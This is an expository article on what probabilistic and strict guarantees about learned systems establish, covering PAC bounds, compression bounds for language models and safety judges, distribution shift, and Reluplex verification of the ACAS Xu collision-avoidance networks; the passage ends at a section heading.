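# What probabilistic guarantees about learned systems can and cannot establish

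## What a probabilistic guarantee says

A probabilistic guarantee is a proved or statistically justified statement that some bound on a system's behaviour holds with at least a stated probability, under stated assumptions. For learned systems, which acquire their behaviour from data instead of explicit instructions, the usual form goes back to *A Theory of the Learnable*, by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant (1984). Valiant asked which rules a machine could learn from examples in a feasible number of steps, and required only that the machine very probably learn a rule that is very nearly right. This form was later named *probably approximately correct*, or PAC. Researchers have since extended it from programs that classify things to agents that act, and some now look for comparable guarantees about the safety of AI systems. The value of such a guarantee depends on details that its headline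 figure leaves out.

### Two probabilities in one sentence

A probabilistic guarantee about a program that sorts photographs into dogs and everything else might be "with 99% confidence, the error rate is at most 1%". Both percentages are probabilities, and readers easily confuse them.

The error rate concerns photographs. It is the chance that the program mislabels the next photograph, provided that photograph comes from the same source as the ones used in training. The tolerated rate is ε (epsilon). The confidence concerns the making of the program. Someone collected a random batch of labelled photographs and a training procedure turned the batch into a program; another batch would have produced another program, with another error rate. The chance of a batch that leads to an error rate above ε is at most δ (delta), here also 1%, and the confidence is 1 − δ. With h for the learned rule, f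 for the correct one and D for the source of inputs, the claim reads:

Pr over training batches [ Pr over new inputs x from D [ h(x) ≠ f(x) ] ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

One probability is nested inside the other, and they are taken over different things. In *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025), which applies the definition to rules about strings of symbols, the inner probability is over strings, and the outer one is over both the samples the learner draws and the learner's own random choices.

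Both ε and δ are needed. The class notes *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) concede that δ can seem unnatural at first. *A Probably Approximately Correct Analysis of Group Testing Algorithms* (2024) explains that δ is there because the error of a learned rule depends on the training examples, which are random. Servedio (2025) writes in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* that bringing ε to zero might require the learner to see every possible input, since it could otherwise get a very rare "corner case" wrong, and that δ cannot reach zero because the learner may draw an unlucky sample, such as one in which every dog is a poodle.

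Valiant used a single parameter for both ε and δ and remarked that two would be more precise. He illustrated the idea with an urn holding many marbles of a few types. With probability above 99 percent, a large enough random handful will miss only types that together make up less than 1 percent of the marbles. That 1 percent limit corresponds to ε, and δ is the chance of drawing an unusual handful that exceeds it.

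Suppose a thousand teams each train a program to recognize dogs, each using its own batch of photographs. On average, at most ten of the programs will have an error rate above 1%. The guarantee doesn't limit how high those error rates are, so they could be 2% or 60%, and it gives the teams no way to tell which programs are affected. The chance that a randomly chosen team's program mislabels its next photograph is at most ε + δ, about 2%. But this sum combines the risk of a mistake on one photograph with the risk of a defective program, which stays defective for as long as people use it.

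### What can be random

In the dog example the training batch supplies the outer randomness. Other guarantees put it elsewhere, and the same "99%" then means something else.

An evaluator can freeze the program and measure its error rate on photographs held back from training. The thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) states that, with probability 1 − δ over draws of the held-out data, the true error rate exceeds the measured one by at most a margin that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of test items. Because the program is fixed, the bound fails only when the draw of test photographs happens to make the measured error rate too low.

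An agent adds further sources of randomness. It may act partly at random, for instance when deciding whether to try an unfamiliar action, and its surroundings may respond unpredictably. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, study agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn through trial, error and reward. They sample whole runs, each a starting state followed by a chain of chance transitions, and bound the probability that a run breaks a safety rule. (They write δ for the confidence itself, so the notation needs checking from paper to paper.) Their theorem requires that runs sampled in training represent the runs the agent will produce in deployment. They call this assumption trivial, but the guarantee seems to depend heavily on it, and their own introduction lists differences between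 training and deployment among the obstacles to safety.

The truth itself can also be the random element. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a set of weights on the hypotheses it considers, and updates them with data to get a posterior. Some guarantees for such learners hold only on average over the prior, and Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) set them aside for that reason in *Unifying PAC and Regret*. If a hypothesis has a prior weight of one in a thousand, the learner can fail every time that hypothesis is true, and a 99.9% guarantee can still hold. But a Bayesian can properly speak of a 99% chance that *this* program is good. When only the training batch is random, the finished program either meets the bound or doesn't, and the 99% describes the procedure that produced it.

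### Some terms

A *strict guarantee* is a proof that a property holds for every case in a specified set, not just with some probability. For example, it could establish that a thermostat program never switches the heater on at any reading between 25 and 40 degrees. Prashant and Easwaran note that classical proofs of this kind for controllers need a known model of how the system moves from state to state, which is often missing for learned agents.

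Every guarantee of acceptable behaviour, strict or probabilistic, needs a *specification*, the formal statement of what counts as acceptable. For example, a specification might require a car's average speed over a journey to stay below the limit. Prashant and Easwaran use nearly the same example to show that the form of a specification matters. Marking individual moments as safe or unsafe cannot express a limit on an average, so they mark whole or partial runs instead. A specification is usually a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want, as a speed limit is for careful driving.

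*Regret* measures how much worse a learner does, over its whole run, than a specified comparison policy. A learner that earns 900 points when the best fixed policy would have earned 1,000 has a regret of 100. A *trap* is a situation that a learner can enter in one or a few actions and from which it can no longer reach good outcomes. For example, a cleaning robot is in a trap if it is at the bottom of a staircase it cannot climb.

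*Realizability* is the assumption that the true environment or rule is among the hypotheses the learner considers. It fails, for example, when the learner considers only straight lines and the true relation is a curve. In the standard PAC setting, as Servedio describes it, the learner is promised that the correct rule belongs to a class it knows in advance. *Distribution shift* is a separate matter, in which the inputs in use differ from those in training or testing. Servedio's example is an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest.

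### "For every" and "probably"

Suppose a maker sells the same robot to 100 warehouses, numbered 1 to 100. The training procedure picks one of these numbers at random, and the resulting robot will crash only in the warehouse with that number. The probability that the robot is safe in any given warehouse is 99%, but the probability that it is safe in all of them is zero, because it will crash in one of them whichever number is picked.

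In symbols, the maker can truthfully offer

for every warehouse w: Pr [ safe in w ] ≥ 0.99

and cannot offer

Pr [ for every warehouse w: safe in w ] ≥ 0.99.

Suppose instead that one training run in a hundred yields a robot that crashes in every warehouse, while the others yield robots that never crash. Each warehouse still has a 99% chance of avoiding a crash, but the chance that all of them avoid one is now also 99%, compared with about 37% if crashes were independent. So even if we know that a robot is usually safe in each environment, we can infer very little about the chance that it is safe in all of them at once. The manager of one warehouse may need only the guarantee for each environment, but the maker or a regulator has to consider the chance of safety in all of them.

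The standard PAC definition uses the weaker order for data distributions. In the definition that *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024) gives, "for every distribution" comes before the probability, so the samples on which the guarantee fails can differ from one distribution to another. For the rules a learner might choose, however, the weaker order may not be enough. If a rule is fixed in advance, its error on a large random sample will probably be close to its true error. But a training procedure picks a rule after looking at the sample, and it may pick one whose error on that sample is lower than its true error. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) concludes that the analysis needs a stronger law, which keeps measured and true errors close for all rules in the class simultaneously.

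The same issue arises when results are checked repeatedly over time. A company that computes a new 95% confidence interval each evening of an experiment has a 95% chance of being right on any evening it names beforehand, but a smaller chance of being right on every evening. Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026), in *Confidence Horizons*, attribute the difference to whether "for all t" stands outside or inside the probability statement. When it is outside, the guarantee does not allow the analyst to keep looking and decide from the data when to stop. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, construct intervals with it inside, which are valid at all times at once. These intervals are wider, but one of the constructions stays within twice the ordinary width while the sample grows by five orders of magnitude. Mathis and Waudby-Smith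 offer a compromise in which the intervals are approximately valid over a limited window of sample sizes but not after it.

Dann and colleagues move another quantifier, the one over ε. An ordinary PAC bound for a reinforcement learner fixes one ε and limits the number of episodes in which the learner falls short of the best policy by more than ε. A learner can satisfy this bound and still fall short by half of ε in every episode forever. Their *Uniform-PAC* criterion requires the bounds for every ε to hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. A learner that meets it converges to the best policy with high probability.

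### Small risks, repeated

If a system fails with probability one in a million at each use, and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one failure in a million uses is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63.

If a system has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each use, and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in a million uses is about 63%. Over a hundred thousand uses the chance is just under 10%, and over ten million uses at least one failure is almost certain. To keep the risk over a million uses to 1%, the risk per use must be about one in a hundred million.

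The chance of seeing any failure over many uses depends on whether failures are independent. Suppose that one copy of the system in a million has a defect that makes it fail at every use, and that the other copies never fail. A buyer who draws a copy at random faces a risk of one in a million per use, but the chance of seeing any failure in a million uses is also only one in a million. A buyer who draws the defective copy sees a million failures, so the expected number of failures is one, just as it would be if failures were independent. Without knowing how failures depend on each other, the only safe upper limit on the chance of any failure is the sum of the per-use risks. Here that sum is 1, which rules nothing out.

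Adding up the risks of individual steps works when each risk is small enough. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) uses this method for an agent that must stay within a safe region for a whole run. To keep the total risk below δ over steps 0 to T, the designer limits the risk at each step to δ/(T + 1). For a thousand steps and a total risk of 1%, the limit is one in a hundred thousand per step. The paper notes that there may be no policy that meets so strict a limit.

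Repetition also affects ε and δ differently, because the user is exposed to ε at every use but to δ only once per training run. At an error rate of 1%, the program makes ten mistakes on average in a thousand photographs, however often the owner retrains it. But if the owner retrains every week on fresh, independent data and δ is 1%, the chance that at least one of the year's 52 programs exceeds its error bound can be as high as 41%.

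### Averages and worst events

Suppose a proof shows that the average harm per use is at most one unit. This bound holds if no use ever does more than one unit of harm. It also holds if one use in a million does a million units and the rest are harmless, in which case a million independent uses have the 63% chance just computed of including at least one such event. A bound on the average limits how often a large harm can happen, provided the measure counts that harm at its full size and has no negative values to offset it, but not the size of the worst event. An error rate is an even cruder measure because it counts every mistake as one.

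A regret bound has the same limitation because it bounds a sum. In Dann and colleagues' example of drug treatment, total regret cannot distinguish a few severe complications from many minor side effects, and an algorithm with an optimal regret bound could still give infinitely many patients the worst possible treatment. Averages over time can also mislead, though less obviously. *On the Proportion of Time that a Conventional Confidence Interval Covers* (2026) considers ordinary intervals that an analyst recomputes as data arrive. In most runs, the intervals contain the true value for a noticeably larger share of the time than their nominal level, but in a few improbable runs they miss it for long stretches, which brings the average down to the nominal level.

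This matters most for a *catastrophe*, a failure whose harm nobody can repair and no later good performance can outweigh. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, *Learning Theory*, notes that an average-case regret bound still permits single errors, and that proofs about some oversight methods establish a property such as honesty only in a 1 − ε fraction of cases. In a high-stakes setting, the remaining ε may include a catastrophic failure. That failure can also happen more often than ε, because ε weights inputs by how often they occur in the assumed source, while an attacker who has found a bad input can submit it every time.

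### Four questions

These distinctions come down to four questions that a reader can put to any guarantee:

1. What is random?
2. What quantity does the guarantee bound?
3. What does it assume?
4. Which failures remain possible?

If the dog program's 99% comes from a standard PAC theorem, the random element is the batch of labelled photographs. The theorem bounds how often the program mislabels new photographs from the same source, regardless of how serious each mistake is. It assumes that the photographs are drawn independently from an unchanging source, that their labels are correct, and that the true rule is among those the learner can choose. An unlucky batch can still lead to any error rate, and even after a good batch the program may mislabel up to one photograph in a hundred, which might include every greyhound. The bound does not cover photographs from another source or from someone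 who wants the program to fail.

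## An error bound for a trained classifier or language model

The number of photographs required for the dog program's guarantee depends on how many rules the training procedure can choose from. In the simplest case of Valiant's model, the learner has a finite set H of hypotheses, or candidate rules, one of which is perfect. The learner returns any hypothesis that labels all m training examples correctly.

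### Counting hypotheses

Call a hypothesis bad if its true error rate is above ε. A bad hypothesis labels one random example correctly with probability below 1 − ε, so it labels m independent examples correctly with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The set contains at most |H| bad hypotheses, where |H| is its size. The chance that at least one of them fits the whole batch cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances, |H|e^(−εm). Adding up the chances in this way is known as the union bound. If we require the sum to be at most δ and solve for m, we get

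m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With that many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that *every* hypothesis that fits the batch has an error rate of at most ε, so the bound holds whichever one the learner picks.

If twenty yes-or-no settings determine the rule, H has 2^20 members, about a million, and ln|H| is about 13.9. For ε = δ = 0.01, ln(1/δ) is about 4.6, so about 1,850 examples suffice. Each further setting doubles the number of hypotheses but requires only about 69 more examples.

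A neural network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each has 16 billion such settings. The same formula requires about 1.1 trillion labelled examples for this network. With a million examples, it gives an upper bound of about 11,000 on the error rate, although even a network that is always wrong has an error rate of only 1. Researchers call a bound *vacuous* when it is no better than what we knew without any data, or than the error rate of random guessing.

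### Testing on held-out data

A developer can avoid counting hypotheses by testing the finished program on held-out photographs. Hoeffding's inequality applies to averages of independent quantities that lie between 0 and 1. If each mistake scores 1 and each correct label 0, then for m test photographs and a margin t,

Pr [ |measured error − true error| ≥ t ] ≤ 2e^(−2mt²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives m = ln(2/δ)/(2t²). For a margin of 0.01 at 99% confidence, the developer needs about 26,500 photographs. The size of the network does not appear in the formula, so a program with a trillion parameters needs no more test photographs than one with ten. The number is larger than 1,850 because the test has to work for any true error rate, including rates near 50%, where chance variation is greatest. (A test without a single error supports a stronger claim, which the section on test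 records takes up.)

The inequality assumes that the developer fixed the program before drawing the test photographs. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 programs on the same 1,000 photographs, and every program guesses "dog" or "not dog" at random. All have a true error rate of 50%, but the best of them will probably show a measured error of about 45%. If the developer wrote down the 1,000 candidates before drawing the photographs, the union bound corrects for this by replacing ln(2/δ) with ln(2,000/δ). For a margin of 0.01, the required test grows from 26,500 photographs to only about 61,000.

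This repair fails when test results influence which program the developer builds next. For example, the developer could reverse the answers of every guesser that scored below half, then let all 1,000 vote. The majority vote would be right about 79% of the time on the same photographs, but still only half the time on new ones. The developer used the test results to construct the vote, so it was not among the thousand candidates. Teams that consult one benchmark for years to decide what to try next do something similar, though usually with less extreme results.

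### From counting to compression

Held-out tests also take labelled data away from training. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, add that such tests give little insight into which properties of a model make it perform well on new inputs. Both are reasons to look for bounds that can be computed from the training data.

Counting all hypotheses equally cannot produce such a bound for large networks. As Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, some parameter settings of a flexible network fit the training data but mislabel the test data, while others get both right. A useful bound has to distinguish the setting that training finds from the rest.

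One way to do this is to divide the failure probability unequally. The union bound above in effect gives each hypothesis the same share of δ. A researcher can instead choose a prior P before seeing the data and give hypothesis h the share δP(h). The shares still add up to at most δ. Hoeffding's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all hypotheses at once,

true error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ).

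The bound doesn't require that a perfect hypothesis exist or that anyone believe the prior. A badly chosen prior makes the bound loose but not false.

Compression supplies a good prior. The researcher fixes a coding scheme in advance and assigns a weight of about 2^(−C) to each hypothesis whose code is C bits long. The term ln(1/P(h)) is then about 0.69C, plus a small amount for marking where the code ends. The bound therefore depends on the compressed size of the trained network instead of the number of possible networks. With a million examples, a compressed file of about 7,200 bits, less than a kilobyte, puts the bound five percentage points above the training error. The 16 billion bits of the uncompressed network would put it more than 7,000 points above.

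*PAC-Bayes* bounds extend the idea from one network to a distribution Q over networks. Researchers call Q a posterior, although it need not come from Bayes' rule. The system draws a network from Q for each prediction. In the bound, ln(1/P(h)) is replaced by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to Q, which measures how far Q has moved from the prior. If small random changes to the weights barely affect accuracy, Q can stay broad and therefore close to P, which keeps the penalty low.

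Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this in 2017. They searched for the Q that minimizes the bound, and obtained a non-vacuous bound for a three-layer network that classifies handwritten digits. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) recounts that work and notes that most results in this line hold for a randomized or compressed version of a network and may not hold for the original.

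### Bounds for language models

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Lotfi and colleagues bound two kinds of loss for such a model. *Top-1 error* is the share of tokens for which the model's first guess is wrong. *Bits per dimension* is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Hoeffding's inequality requires a loss with an upper limit, but −log₂ p has none because p can be arbitrarily close to zero. Lotfi and colleagues therefore cap the loss by mixing a small uniform component into the model's predictions. They count each document as one example because the tokens in a text depend on each other.

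To make the file small enough, they trained GPT-2 small, a network of 124 million parameters, in a form with far fewer adjustable numbers. The resulting bounds, 12.12 bits and a top-1 error of 96.41%, are only modestly better than guessing, and the compressed model often writes ungrammatical text. An ordinary version of the same network does much better on held-out documents, with 4.35 bits compared with the compressed model's 10.53, but its bound is 70.76 bits, which is vacuous.

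In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) came closer to models that people use. They count tokens instead of documents, which gives them many more examples, and use a martingale inequality that allows each token to depend on the ones before it. On a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens, they computed bounds for publicly available LLaMA2 models that others had already compressed to 2 bits per parameter. The bound for the 70-billion-parameter model is looser than the one for the 7-billion-parameter model, mainly because its file is larger. By the formula above, the larger model's 140 billion bits add roughly 20 percentage points to the top-1 error, while the smaller model's 14 billion bits add about 6.

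This gain changes what the theorem bounds. The bounded quantity is an average over the contexts that occurred in the sample, with only the next token drawn again, so the theorem does not cover new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues defend this quantity by showing that the next token is often hard to predict even when the context is known, so memorizing the sample would not be enough. They also find that, among GPT-2 models of several sizes, an approximation of the quantity has a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. This correlation is evidence that the quantity is relevant, but it comes from a few models and doesn't extend the theorem to new texts.

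A larger model need not have a looser bound if its training data grow with it. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) studies models whose size and data increase together in the proportion that makes the best use of computing power. As these models grow, the number of parameters per token stays constant, while the variance of the loss and the error from rounding the parameters both fall, so the gap between training loss and true loss shrinks.

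Error bounds are also loose because many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026), in *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, add up the prior probabilities of all implementations that have the same loss on every input in a declared set. If two of three equally likely implementations behave alike, this reduces the bound's complexity term by exactly one bit. In a case small enough to check exhaustively, with nine weights that each take one of three values, the term fell from 15.265 bits to 11.943. They also report non-vacuous bounds for complete language models, tighter than those they get from compressing the weights.

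Non-vacuous is still a low standard for a bound. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a measured loss of 6.43 bits for Google's Gemma-2B and a bound more than twice as high. For GPT-2 Small, reducing the calibration sample from 200,000 to 32,000 raises the bound to 20.11 bits, which is higher than the loss from random guessing. The table lists these results together, but its rows use different data and bound somewhat different averages, so it cannot be used to rank the methods.

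| Work | Model | Bound, bits | Bound, top-1 error | Random guess, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotfi and colleagues (2023) | GPT-2 small, compressed in training | 12.12 | 96.41% | 15.62 |
| Lotfi and colleagues (2024) | GPT-2 small, compressed after training | 7.61 | 74.82% | 15.62 |
| Lotfi and colleagues (2024) | LLaMA2-7B, 2-bit | 4.28 | 47.50% | 14.97 |
| Lotfi and colleagues (2024) | LLaMA2-70B, 2-bit | 6.39 | 58.26% | 14.97 |
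| *Sparse Semantic Dimension* | GPT-2 Small | 14.84 | – | 15.62 |
| *Sparse Semantic Dimension* | Gemma-2B | 13.60 | – | 17.97 |

### Counting only the fine-tuning

Developers usually start from a general base model and adjust it for a task. Some much tighter bounds from 2026 count only the length of the adjustment. They can leave out the base model if it is fixed before anyone draws the sample, because it can then be part of the decoder.

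Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) use this in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They start with Qwen3.5-4B, which has about four billion parameters, and train a "teacher" version by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. They then train a "student" version, in which only 3,984 numbers can change, to imitate the teacher, and round each of those numbers to one of five levels. Encoding the whole update takes between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, depending on the subject. The teacher's size does not enter the bound, which depends on the final update and not on how it was found.

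They give lower bounds on accuracy, at 95% confidence, in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The bounds are 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. For mathematics, we can reconstruct most of the gap between the bound and the student's measured accuracy from the formula. With an update of 7,726 bits and 456,285 training questions, the penalty is nearly 8 points. The randomness of the model's answers adds about one more point, and measuring accuracy on a subsample of 4,096 questions adds about two.

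Lamb and colleagues go further for "judges", language models that classify another model's responses as safe or unsafe. Their smallest example update to Llama Guard 3 uses one 2-bit number for each of the 32 layers and a 16-bit scale shared by all of them, 80 bits in total. They bound the judge's rate of wrong classifications and its *Brier risk*, the average squared difference between the probability it gives and the correct answer. With an 80-bit update and 10,000 labelled responses, the simple formula above would give an error bound about 6 percentage points above the training error at 95% confidence. Their own inequality gives a tighter bound when the error is small.

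A held-out test still gives a tighter bound when there is enough data for one. The same 10,000 responses, kept out of training, would give a one-sided margin of about 1.2 points. For Zhu and colleagues' models, 4,096 fresh questions would give a margin of about 2 points instead of 6 to 11. Compression bounds are therefore most useful in practice when labelled examples are too scarce to set any aside. Otherwise, they mainly help explain why training worked.

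The low count also depends on the base model being independent of the sample used for the certificate, as Lamb and colleagues require. Zhu and colleagues' general-knowledge questions come partly from public collections such as MMLU and Med-QA, which may well have been in a recent base model's original training data. If so, the prior contains information about the sample, and the proof does not apply as it stands. Bounds that count the bits of the whole model avoid this problem because the count includes whatever the model memorized.

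### When the examples do not match the use

All of these results need a sample that represents the inputs the system will meet. The PAC, Hoeffding and fine-tuning bounds also need independent examples. Suppose the 26,500 test photographs are frames from 50 videos, and the program gets each video's frames either all right or all wrong. The developer then has only 50 independent results, and the margin at 99% confidence is 23 percentage points instead of 1. Random sampling from a fixed collection restores independence, as Lotfi and colleagues note in their 2023 paper, but the bound then applies to that collection, not to the process that produced it.

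Distribution shift is harder to repair. Let P be the distribution behind the sample and Q the distribution in use. Their *total variation distance*, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of labelled inputs. The inputs that a program gets wrong form one such set, so

error in use ≤ error under P + TV(P, Q).

If a test puts the first term at no more than 2%, but 30% of the photographs in use are night scenes, which the test never included, the bound rises to 32% even if nothing else has changed. If all of them are night scenes, the distance is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. The bound has to be this loose because a program that is accurate on daytime photographs could still be wrong about every dog at night.

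The distance can also be 1 when the shift is harmless. A new camera that leaves a faint mark in the corner of every picture separates the two distributions completely, even if the program ignores the mark. Shai Ben-David and colleagues therefore developed a bound that considers only differences that the hypotheses can detect:

error in use ≤ error under P + d + λ.

The rate at which two hypotheses in H disagree can differ between P and Q, and d is the largest such difference for any pair. λ is the lowest sum of the errors under P and Q that any single hypothesis in H achieves. If no hypothesis in H depends on the camera's mark, d can be close to zero.

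For large networks, this often helps little. A sufficiently flexible set contains two networks that agree on every old picture and disagree on every new one, which makes d equal to 1 and the bound vacuous. Nobody can estimate λ without labels from the new setting. If a company reverses its policy on which responses are acceptable, the inputs stay the same and d is zero, but every hypothesis that was right before is now wrong. λ is then 1, and the bound is again vacuous.

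Fresh labelled data from the new setting solve the problem. Zhu and colleagues tested each of their four models on the other three subjects and obtained non-vacuous bounds in all twelve cases. No compression penalty applies, because they had fixed the models before drawing the new sample. Nine bounds exceeded the base model's accuracy, but the bound for the database model on mathematics was 4 points below it. This amounts to a held-out test for each setting, so someone has to know about the new setting and have labels for it before the system is used there.

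A deployed judge may need to be recertified often, because Lamb and colleagues assume that the supervised model's weights, its instructions, the way it generates text and the distribution of users' prompts all stay the same. The certified sample may include hostile prompts, but users who invent a new kind of attack change the distribution. AISI expects errors in high-stakes settings to arise partly from the shift between training and deployment, and these bounds give no protection against that shift.

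### Which inputs fail, and how badly

Even a tight bound for the right distribution limits only the average error rate. Suppose that 1% of the responses a judge sees are harmful. A judge that approves everything then has an error rate of 1%, which meets a certified bound of 2%. To estimate what fraction of harmful responses a judge misses, the developer needs a separate sample of harmful responses. A margin of 0.01 at 99% confidence requires 26,500 of them, and finding that many by random sampling requires labelling about 2.65 million responses.

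Improving a model's average performance can even make it worse on rare cases. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) compares two driving models trained to imitate people. Model A predicts more accurately where a human would steer on a wide, empty road, while model B responds better to rare hazards. Because wide, empty roads are so common, A can have the lower average loss and still be far more dangerous. If hazards occur in one scene in 100,000, failing at every one adds only a thousandth of a percentage point to the error rate. The paper proposes a separate requirement and test distribution for hazards.

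An error rate ignores severity, so a developer may choose a loss that gives a fatal collision its full weight. But Hoeffding's margin grows in proportion to the range of possible losses. If the worst outcome is a million times as bad as an ordinary mistake, the margin for a given number of examples is a million times as wide, and narrowing it to its original width takes a trillion times as many examples. Inequalities that use the variance of the loss can need far fewer. But if the worst outcome never occurs in the sample, neither the average loss nor the measured variance will reflect it.

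## A strict proof about a neural network

A strict guarantee must be proved for every input in the specified set, however rare, whereas a bound on the average error rate gives rare inputs less weight than common ones. The best-known example for neural networks concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used a program of the same name to prove several properties of an early prototype.

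ACAS Xu advises an aircraft how to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Its developers originally stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which is a lot of memory for certified avionics. They also tried 45 small neural networks that together take up less than three megabytes. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation determine which network runs. That network takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five possible advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict", which means no turn, and weak or strong turns to the left or right.

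### From a network to linear constraints

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties of these networks. Property 3 concerns an intruder that is almost straight ahead and coming closer. It requires that "clear of conflict" never have the lowest score when

- the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet,
- the intruder's direction is within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead,
- its heading differs from the ownship's by at least 3.10 radians, where π would be exactly opposite,
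- the ownship flies at 980 feet per second or faster, and the intruder at 960 or faster.

This region contains infinitely many inputs, so nobody can test them one by one. Reluplex instead uses algebra to search for a counterexample. Each network has 300 hidden units in six layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum x of the previous layer's values and outputs max(0, x), a function known as ReLU. If x ≥ 0, the unit is *active* and outputs x. If x ≤ 0, it is *inactive* and outputs 0. Both cases consist of linear equations and inequalities.

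The limits of the region are also linear, and so is the condition for a counterexample, which is that "clear of conflict" scores no higher than any other advisory. Choosing a case for every unit therefore gives a linear system. The simplex method, an algorithm from linear programming, can determine whether that system has a solution. If no choice of cases gives a system with a solution, no counterexample exists and the property holds for the whole region.

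A two-unit network with output max(0, x) + max(0, −x) shows how this works. To prove that the output stays below 1.5 for every x between −1 and 1, we can check four cases, one for each combination of active and inactive units, which together cover all of the infinitely many inputs. If only the first unit is active, the output is x, which is at most 1. If only the second is active, the output is −x, which is also at most 1. If both are active or both are inactive, x must be 0, so the output is 0.

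With 300 units there are 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. Reluplex avoids most of them by putting off the choice between cases. It lets a unit's values temporarily violate the ReLU rule, repairs them as the search goes on, and splits the problem into two cases only after repairing the same unit five times. It also tracks the range of values each unit can take. If a unit's sum is always positive in the region, the unit must be active and needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that these ranges settled all the other units after Reluplex had split about 10% of them.

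For property 3, Reluplex needed 52,080 splits across the 42 networks to which the property applies, or about 1,240 per network. It proved the property for all of them in just under eight hours, an average of 11 minutes each. Other properties were harder or turned out to be false:

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1: for a distant, much slower intruder, the "clear of conflict" score stays below a threshold | proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
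| 2: in the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3: no "clear of conflict" for an intruder ahead and approaching | proved for 42 networks | 8 hours |
| 7: no strong turn when vertical separation is large | no answer for the 1 network tested | timed out |
| 8: after a weak left turn and with large vertical separation, only another weak left turn or "clear of conflict" | false for the 1 network tested | 11 hours |

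Property 7 covers the network's entire range of inputs, which helps explain why it was so difficult.

Katz and colleagues also proved that we should not expect any method to be fast on every network. They showed how to turn any 3-SAT problem into a question about a ReLU network. In 3-SAT, a standard type of logic puzzle, the goal is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three statements to be true. One unit can check a clause, because if s of the statements are true, 1 − max(0, 1 − s) is 1 when s is at least one and 0 when s is zero. The network then adds up the results, and a counterexample exists exactly when some input satisfies all the clauses. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which most computer scientists consider impossible. All known methods that always reach an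 answer take exponential time in the worst case.

The proofs' one technical weakness is that Reluplex rounds numbers as it calculates, because exact arithmetic would be at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated error and corrected it when it became too large, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct result.

### How far verifiers had come by 2025

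Since 2020, developers of verifiers have compared their programs in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers seven tools and 25 sets of problems. In a typical problem, the tool must determine whether an image classifier gives the same answer for every image within a small distance of a given one. The winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates guaranteed upper and lower limits for each unit, layer by layer, and splits the problem into cases only where these limits are too loose to settle the question. It runs on graphics processors and can handle many kinds of networks, including the transformers that language models use.

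The ACAS Xu networks were still among the problems in 2025. Another set is named after VGG-16, an image classifier whose standard version has about 138 million parameters, roughly 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. Developers attempt the problems in this set, but its inclusion doesn't show that they can prove the properties within the time limit. A language model with 70 billion parameters is about 500 times larger than VGG-16. It would also be harder to verify because a useful property would have to cover a huge variety of texts instead of small changes to one image.

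One competitor, NNV, has moved from strict to probabilistic guarantees for some large networks. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that works from sampled inputs and, its developers say, scales better.

The scoring rules also show that the tools can be wrong. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, but the organizers usually don't know the right answer beforehand. If two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must produce a counterexample, which the organizers check by running the network. They have no equally simple way to check a claim that no counterexample exists. Accepting that claim means trusting the tool's code, unless the tool also produces a proof that another program can check.

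### Every input in the region, and none outside it

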